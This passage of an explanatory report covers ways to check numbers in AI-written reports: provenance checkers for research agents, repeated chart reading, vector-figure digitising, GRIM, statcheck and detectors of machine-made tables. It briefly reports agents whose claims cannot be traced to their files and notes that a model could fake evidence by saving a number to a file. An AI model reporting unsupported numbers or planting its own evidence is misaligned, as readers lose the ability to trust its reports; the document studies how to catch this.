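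Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 of the submissions, which contained 14,577 claims. On average, it certified 76% of the claims by GPT-6 Astra, 63% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol and 8–17% of those by each of the other seven agents. When Claude Opus 5.5 was the agent, 99% of the values it reported occurred somewhere in its files, but the checker certified only 14% of its claims.

The study attributes the gap between agents to how traceable their numbers are, because in the labelled sample the checker found about half of the traceable claims for both GPT-5.6 Sol and the other agents. That rate can't hold across all 99 submissions. If a checker finds half of the traceable claims and 92% of the claims it certifies are correct, it can certify at most about 54% of all claims. It must have found a larger share of the traceable claims for the two OpenAI agents, perhaps because their files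 had clearer labels.

### "Not certified" does not mean false

The checker did not certify 126 of the 211 claims, but people judged 80 of those 126 traceable. Deleting every uncertified number would therefore have removed 80 supported numbers along with the 46 unsupported ones.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked at why the checker had missed 37 traceable claims and found reasons unrelated to whether the numbers were right. In 13 cases, the checker found the right entry but the score fell just short, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and so had many words unrelated to any one of them. In 6 cases, nearby decoys matched equally well. In the other 18, a different entry scored higher, often a log line or an entry with a vague label.

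It is usually safe to skip the provenance check for a certified number, but an uncertified one needs to be checked by a person or another method. The language model can help sort the uncertified claims. On the subset of 129, it labeled 50 of the uncertified claims traceable, 40 of them correctly.

A certified result can also be meaningless. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a paper that compared eight methods and reported a bias of exactly zero for all of them. The numbers passed the system's check because they were in the logs, but the experiment had failed to produce any differences between the methods.

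### Applying this to time-series reports

The study covers research papers, and no published work appears to have tested its checker on reports about sensor data. What follows is inferred from how the checker works.

The lesson about searching for numbers should carry over, because long recordings contain even more candidate values than an agent's result files. The 81% figure should not carry over, because research agents save results from many runs and variants, while a report on one plot may have only two series to confuse.

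The checker itself would need different input. It sets aside bulk data, including tables with more than 200 rows, so a week of readings taken once a minute would leave it with nothing to match. A program would first have to compute the summaries a report might mention and store each with its labels:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Channel | Building B |
| Statistic | Maximum of hourly readings |
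| Period | Tuesday, 00:00 to 24:00 |
| Value and unit | 62.0 kW |
| Source | File name and version |

Two buildings, seven days and five statistics make 70 records. An invented number between 0 and 100 with one decimal place would match one of these records only about 7% of the time, but it would almost always match one of the raw readings.

Word overlap would be too weak a check for these records because their labels are nearly identical. Suppose the claim is "Building B peaked at 80.0 kW" and the only matching record is Building A's peak. If the claim's words are "building", "B", "peak" and "kW" and the record's are "building", "A", "peak" and "kW", they share three of their four words. The score is 3 / (√4 × √4) = 0.75, far above the limit of 0.12. With no other peak within 1 kW, the decoys wouldn't score as high, and the checker would certify a false claim.

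*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) makes the same point with two tables that differ only in which row contains 36 and which contains 7. A method that ignores which number belongs to which row can't tell the tables apart. The paper recommends recording the row, column, period and unit along with each value. For sensor reports, a check should require the channel, period and statistic to match exactly. The verifier for investment memos similarly checks that the company, period, metric and units agree before it compares values.

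Decoys could also stop the checker from certifying a correct number. Hourly averages of 61.8, 62.0 and 62.2 kW, for example, have almost the same labels, so the decoys for 62.0 would match its neighbours and tie with it. Comparing the time exactly would solve this too.

The checker also assumes that the writer copied or rounded a recorded value. If a vision-language model reads Building A's peak off the plot as 78.0 kW, the number won't match the 80.0 in the record. It might match some other record by chance and look misattributed, even though the model read the right mark. The checker would also skip "80 kW", because it ignores whole numbers.

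A system that records each number's source while writing, as Proof-Carrying Numbers does, doesn't have to infer it afterwards. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for research papers, in which every factual claim carries a tag for its source, such as a log line or score entry. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes also storing the field the writer used and the comparison it made, so a reviewer can list every claim whose number differs from its source.

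The tag must also restrict the search. In *Vibe-Trading* (2026), a system for financial analysis, a number has to match a value in the run or field that its reference names, and the same value from another run doesn't count. Files the model wrote or edited don't count as evidence, because the model could then support a number by saving it to a file. For a calculated number, every input needs its own evidence. Even then, the model can tag the wrong record, so a sensor report would need a further check that the channel and period in the sentence match the record.

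## Checking numbers without the data

The person checking a report often doesn't have the data. A health agency may publish a plot only in a PDF, or someone may paste a model's summary into an email and leave out the plot. The checker then can't recompute the claims and has to test them against the plot or each other.

| Method | What goes in | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
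| Reading the plot several times | The image | Readings that vary from run to run | Mistakes that every run repeats |
| Digitising the plot | The image or, better, the vector file | Misread values and times | Mistakes in the plot itself |
| Drawing the claimed values over the plot | The image and the claims | Shifted, skipped and misread points | Wrong labels, and claims that match no single mark |
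| Arithmetic on the text | The report | Numbers that contradict each other | Wrong numbers that agree with each other |
| Looking for signs of machine writing | Tables | Tables that resemble known generated ones | Whether the numbers are true |

### Reading the plot again

A vision-language model often gives a different answer when it reads the same plot again. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, the small chart model TinyChart extracted each of 1,000 charts 20 times. At least one run differed for 99.4% of the charts, and for 49.0% even the size of the table changed. The study, from May 2026, uses this variation to improve the result:

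1. The model extracts the chart as a table up to 20 times.
2. A program matches rows and columns across the tables by the spelling of their labels, and drops any that appear in fewer than 20% of the tables.
3. For each cell, the program takes the median of the extracted values.
4. It stops early once the medians have settled.

Occasional large errors affect the median less than the average. If five runs give Building B's peak as 61, 62, 62, 63 and 26 kW, the average is 54.8 kW but the median is 62 kW. For Llama 4 Scout, averaging the runs raised the score only from 30.41 to 30.49, while taking the median raised it to 33.14.

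The charts have no printed values and show World Bank time series for two or three countries. The scores use RMS, which ignores the order of the points, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | One reading | Median of up to 20 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.0 | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL | 52.9 | 56.2 |
| Seed 1.6 Flash | 35.1 | 43.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30.4 | 33.1 |
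| TinyChart | 28.6 | 29.4 |

The gains are small compared with the differences between models. Seed 1.6 Flash gained the most, but its repeated readings cost $14.63 for the whole set. A single pass with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $11.09 and scored twice as high. Some of the gains came from recovering missing points rather than from reading values more accurately. Wrong values became slightly more common for Llama 4 Scout.

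This check compares a claim with the median reading and considers how much the readings vary. The study measures variation as the readings' median distance from their median, divided by that median. Charts with more variation tended to have lower scores, but the rank correlation was only about −0.34, so variation is a weak warning sign.

Agreement between readings is even less informative, because the readings can share a bias. Suppose each reading of a peak is 3 kW too high, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2 kW. The median of 20 readings has a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.6 kW, but it is still 3 kW too high on average. If a model rounds to the nearest tick every time, all 20 readings of Building B's peak are 60 kW, and the measured variation is zero.

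### Digitising the plot

A person with a calibrated tool such as WebPlotDigitizer doesn't share the model's biases. The tool works on any image, but its precision depends on the resolution and on how carefully the person clicks. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, put that precision at two or three significant figures, enough to tell 74 kW from 80 kW but not 62.0 from 62.1.

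People who check numbers by reading plots also raise some false flags. Zhang and colleagues had another reviewer examine the 131 PlotGround-1k candidates that failed the first check with WebPlotDigitizer. That reviewer kept 45, some of them after correcting the calculation.

If the plot is a vector graphic, the checker can be much more accurate. A PDF or SVG file can store a plot as drawing instructions, with coordinates for every marker and every corner of a line. Software can read the heights from the file and convert them to data values with the usual interpolation formula.

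Sun and Xiao's program, FIGVERIFY, does this automatically. Files store positions so precisely that the main error comes from the axis, whose tick labels are often rounded. The result is accurate to between 0.01% and 0.1% of the axis range, or 0.01 to 0.1 kW on an axis from 0 to 100 kW. On published figures with deposited data, the median relative error was about 0.09%. A plotted line of carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa matched the official monthly record to about 0.05% of the range.

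This precision lets readers check even derived numbers. A 2022 paper on Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, estimated how the best model size grows with computing power and gave a confidence interval about 0.001 wide. Other researchers had already argued that this was implausibly narrow. Sun and Xiao recovered 115 training runs from the vector figure, repeated the fit and got an interval about 0.045 wide. Their fit supported the original estimate of about 0.5.

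Vector files can also contain points that a reader can't see. In *Vector graphics extraction and analysis of electrical resistance data in Nature* (2022), James Hamlin notes that extraction recovers points completely covered by others. But plotting software may leave out points from long lines if removing them makes no visible difference.

The method doesn't work on screenshots or scans. It often doesn't help with the colours of a spectrogram either, because plotting software usually stores those as a bitmap, even inside a PDF. Hamlin writes that if you can select the text in a figure, the figure is probably a vector graphic.

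### Drawing the claimed values over the original

A checker can also draw the claimed values on the plot. For example, if a report puts Building A's peak at 74 kW at 14:00 and a dot drawn there falls visibly below the top of the line, the claim is wrong. Overlaying a whole extracted curve quickly reveals a skipped hour or a switch to the wrong line. A claim that the peak was 9% higher than the day before can't be drawn on a plot of one day, because the plot doesn't contain the data to support it. An average can't be checked with a single dot either, although the plot may support it, so the checker has to calculate it from an extracted curve.

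The overlay needs an axis calibration that is independent of the model's reading. Suppose a model misreads a 0–100 kW axis as 0–80 kW and reports Building B's peak as 49.6 kW instead of 62 kW. If the model then redraws the chart with its misread axis, the peak appears at 62% of the height, as in the original, and only the tick labels differ. If 49.6 kW were plotted on the original axis, the point would be visibly too low.

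FIGVERIFY automates the comparison for vector files. It redraws the recovered data with the same plotting library and compares the stored positions of markers, lines and ticks with the original. A match is strong evidence that the program recovered what the figure shows. A single invented number can easily match something by chance, but a whole curve almost never does. Sun and Xiao calculate that the probability of 20 unrelated points all matching is at most 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ if each coordinate carries 10 bits of information. This bound is too low for time series, where the times usually match anyway and neighbouring values are similar, but a long, irregular curve is still very unlikely to match by chance.

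The comparison leaves out titles, labels and legends. If the legend swaps Buildings A and B, the redrawn figure still matches, but every number taken from it is attributed to the wrong building.

### When the plot is wrong

A false number can pass a check against the plot if the plot doesn't match the data. Zhang and colleagues found eight figures that disagreed with the data deposited for them. In one, a bar ended at about 7.7 instead of 8.28. The axis ran to 8, so the axis limit alone doesn't explain the difference. Another figure showed one group of animals reaching zero survival first, while the data implied that a different group did.

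The researchers found no errors in their own calculations that would explain the differences, and they excluded all eight figures from the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's readings matched all eight, so reading the plots again would not have exposed the discrepancies.

Eight out of 1,205 candidate questions is less than 1%, but the true rate is probably higher, because the agents that wrote the questions had already dropped any value that looked at least 15% off.

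### Checking the text against itself

Without a plot, a checker can still look for numbers that contradict each other. If a report says that Building A used 1,150 kWh, Building B used 620 kWh and the two together used 1,870 kWh, the total doesn't match the sum, which is 1,770. Similarly, "demand rose from 40 to 50 kW, an increase of 20%" is inconsistent, because the increase is 25%. In both cases, the checker can tell that at least one number is wrong, but not which one.

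A check that percentages add up to 100 should allow for rounding. Three equal shares become 33%, 33% and 33%, which add up to 99%. With n shares rounded to whole numbers, the total can be off by up to n/2 percentage points.

Summary statistics also limit each other. The mean has to lie between the minimum and the maximum, and the standard deviation, if it divides by n, can't be larger than

√((maximum − mean) × (mean − minimum)).

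If demand ranged from 20 to 80 kW with a mean of 70, the standard deviation is at most 22.4 kW. Checking a reported standard deviation against this limit is useful because models often get standard deviations wrong.

*sciwrite-lint* (2026), a tool for checking scientific papers, uses language models for many such comparisons. It looks for totals that don't match their parts, sample sizes that change between sections, and text that contradicts a table or figure. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that uses GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers. It found an average of 5.9 per paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference. That figure includes any false alarms and excludes mistakes the checker missed.

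These checks cannot catch a report that is wrong but internally consistent. The LLaVA caption about Malawi, for example, gave the wrong peak date and described a decline that matched that date.

### GRIM and statcheck

GRIM, a test that Nicholas Brown and James Heathers introduced in 2016, checks whether a reported mean is possible. The sum of whole numbers is a whole number, so the mean of N of them must be a multiple of 1/N. Suppose a report gives a mean of 3.48 for 20 whole numbers. Their sum would have to be 20 × 3.48 = 69.6. The nearest possible sums are 69 and 70, which give means of 3.45 and 3.50, so 3.48 is impossible.

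A mean reported to two decimals can fail the GRIM test only if it was computed from fewer than 100 values. With 20 values, only 20 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so GRIM would catch about 80% of invented means. With 90 values, it would catch about 10%.

This limits GRIM's use for time series. If a sensor records whole kilowatts once an hour, GRIM can test the daily mean, and a reported 41.40 kW would be impossible. If the sensor records tenths of a kilowatt, the possible means are about 0.004 kW apart, so every mean reported to two decimals passes. Missing readings change N, and a correct mean may fail the test if it was calculated before the readings were rounded.

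In *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, Pleunes (2025) tried to automate GRIM by having GPT-4o find means and sample sizes in 40 psychology papers. The program flagged 117 means as impossible, but only 20 of them (17%) were among the 61 that Brown and Heathers had marked by hand. Their markings aren't complete, so a few of the other flags may be right, but the program also flagged 13 means in ten papers that contained nothing GRIM could test. It had trouble matching means to sample sizes and recognising which means came from whole numbers. Newer models would probably do better.

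The other well-known tool, statcheck, tests p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. When a paper also reports the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, statcheck can recalculate the p-value from them. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of how it handles rounding. A t-value of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.055, which seems to contradict a reported "p < .05". But the 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, which gives p = 0.0498, so statcheck accepts the claim.

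When Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values, about half of the papers had at least one inconsistency. In one in eight papers, an inconsistency could have changed whether a result counted as significant. Statcheck reads only results in the American Psychological Association's standard format, and it usually misses tables. In a later test, it found 61.2% of the results that people had found.

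Pleunes used GPT-4o-mini to extract the results and found 92.6% of them in 40 of the same articles, though he had excluded eight whose tables were missing from the files. This worked much better than automating GRIM because a test statistic and its p-value usually appear next to each other, while a mean and its sample size may be paragraphs apart. Anyone who wants software to check a report's percentages should therefore have the writer put the start value, end value and change in the same sentence.

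### Signs of machine-made tables

Another approach is to look for statistical patterns typical of generated text, without considering what the numbers mean. Huang, Peng and Qu tested this in *TAB-AUDIT* (March 2026) on papers about language technology. They had GPT-4o write 976 papers with invented results and compared them with 1,012 papers by people.

Their program uses a language model to measure how predictable a table's digits are compared with its headings and labels. Generated tables tend to have conventional headings but less typical digits. The program also measures the table's shape and features of its numbers. Invented tables contain more repeated values and sorted columns, and their numbers are less often the difference or percentage change between other numbers in the table. A classifier combines these measurements into a score for the paper.

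Huang and colleagues set the threshold to flag about 5% of the papers by people:

| Source of the invented papers | Invented papers flagged | Human papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.8% | 5.4% |

The program had seen papers by GPT-4o in training but none by GPT-5.2, and it seems to have learned a lot about how GPT-4o lays out tables. A simpler version that used only the shape of the tables, such as the number of rows and columns, caught 85.1% of the GPT-4o papers. A version that used only the mismatch between digits and headings, with GPT-2 as the language model, caught 14.4%. People also found the task hard. Three doctoral students judged 50 tables, and their scores imply that they would pick the generated table out of a pair about 66% of the time.

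Even a perfect version of this detector would not show whether a number is true. In the test, every machine-made table was invented and the human papers were treated as genuine, but in practice models can report correct measurements and people can make numbers up. A vision-language model's report is machine-made whether it gives Building A's peak as 80 or 74 kW. Huang and colleagues recommend using the detector only to choose which papers a person should examine, not as evidence of fabrication.

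### Why most flags can be false alarms

Take 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong, and suppose a checker reads the plot again and flags every claim that doesn't match its reading. Assume it catches all 50 wrong claims but misreads the plot for 12.5% of the correct ones, which is GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate on PlotGround-1k at a 5% tolerance. It then flags 0.125 × 950 ≈ 119 correct claims, so

119 / (119 + 50) ≈ 70%

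of its flags are false alarms. The checker is right about most of the claims, but there are 19 correct claims for every wrong one.

The result depends heavily on how accurately the checker reads:

| Checker | Correct claims misread | False alarms | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2% tolerance | 26.2% | 249 | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 5% tolerance | 12.5% | 119 | 70% |
| Coding agent that measures pixels, 5% tolerance | 10.0% | 95 | 66% |
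| Person with a digitising tool, 2% tolerance | at most 4% | at most 38 | at most 43% |

A looser tolerance causes fewer false alarms but lets more errors through.

The share of flagged claims that are false alarms also depends on how many claims are wrong. At a 12.5% misreading rate, it falls from 70% to 47% if 125 of the 1,000 claims are wrong instead of 50. Checking is therefore most efficient on reports likely to contain many errors.

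The same problem affects checks on text. *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* found that statcheck correctly accepts at least 96% of consistent results, but its default settings produced 34 correct flags and 26 false ones in that test. If violations of reporting rules, such as "p = .000", count as errors, the numbers are 52 and 8. If GPT-5.2 had fabricated 50 of 1,000 papers, TAB-AUDIT would flag about 11 of them along with 51 genuine papers.

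Flags are still useful for deciding what to check first. In the first example, a person would examine 169 claims instead of 1,000. Zhang and colleagues also suggest using disagreements between a figure and its data to select cases for human review.

Flagging a claim only when two readers both disagree with it can reduce false alarms, but only if the readers make different mistakes. If their errors are independent, both misread a correct claim 1.6% of the time, which leaves about 15 false alarms. If the second reader repeats half of the first one's misreadings, 59 remain. Using the model that wrote the report as a checker is worse still, because it may repeat its original misreading and accept the wrong number. A person with a digitising tool, or a program that reads the vector file, is a better second reader than another run of the same model.
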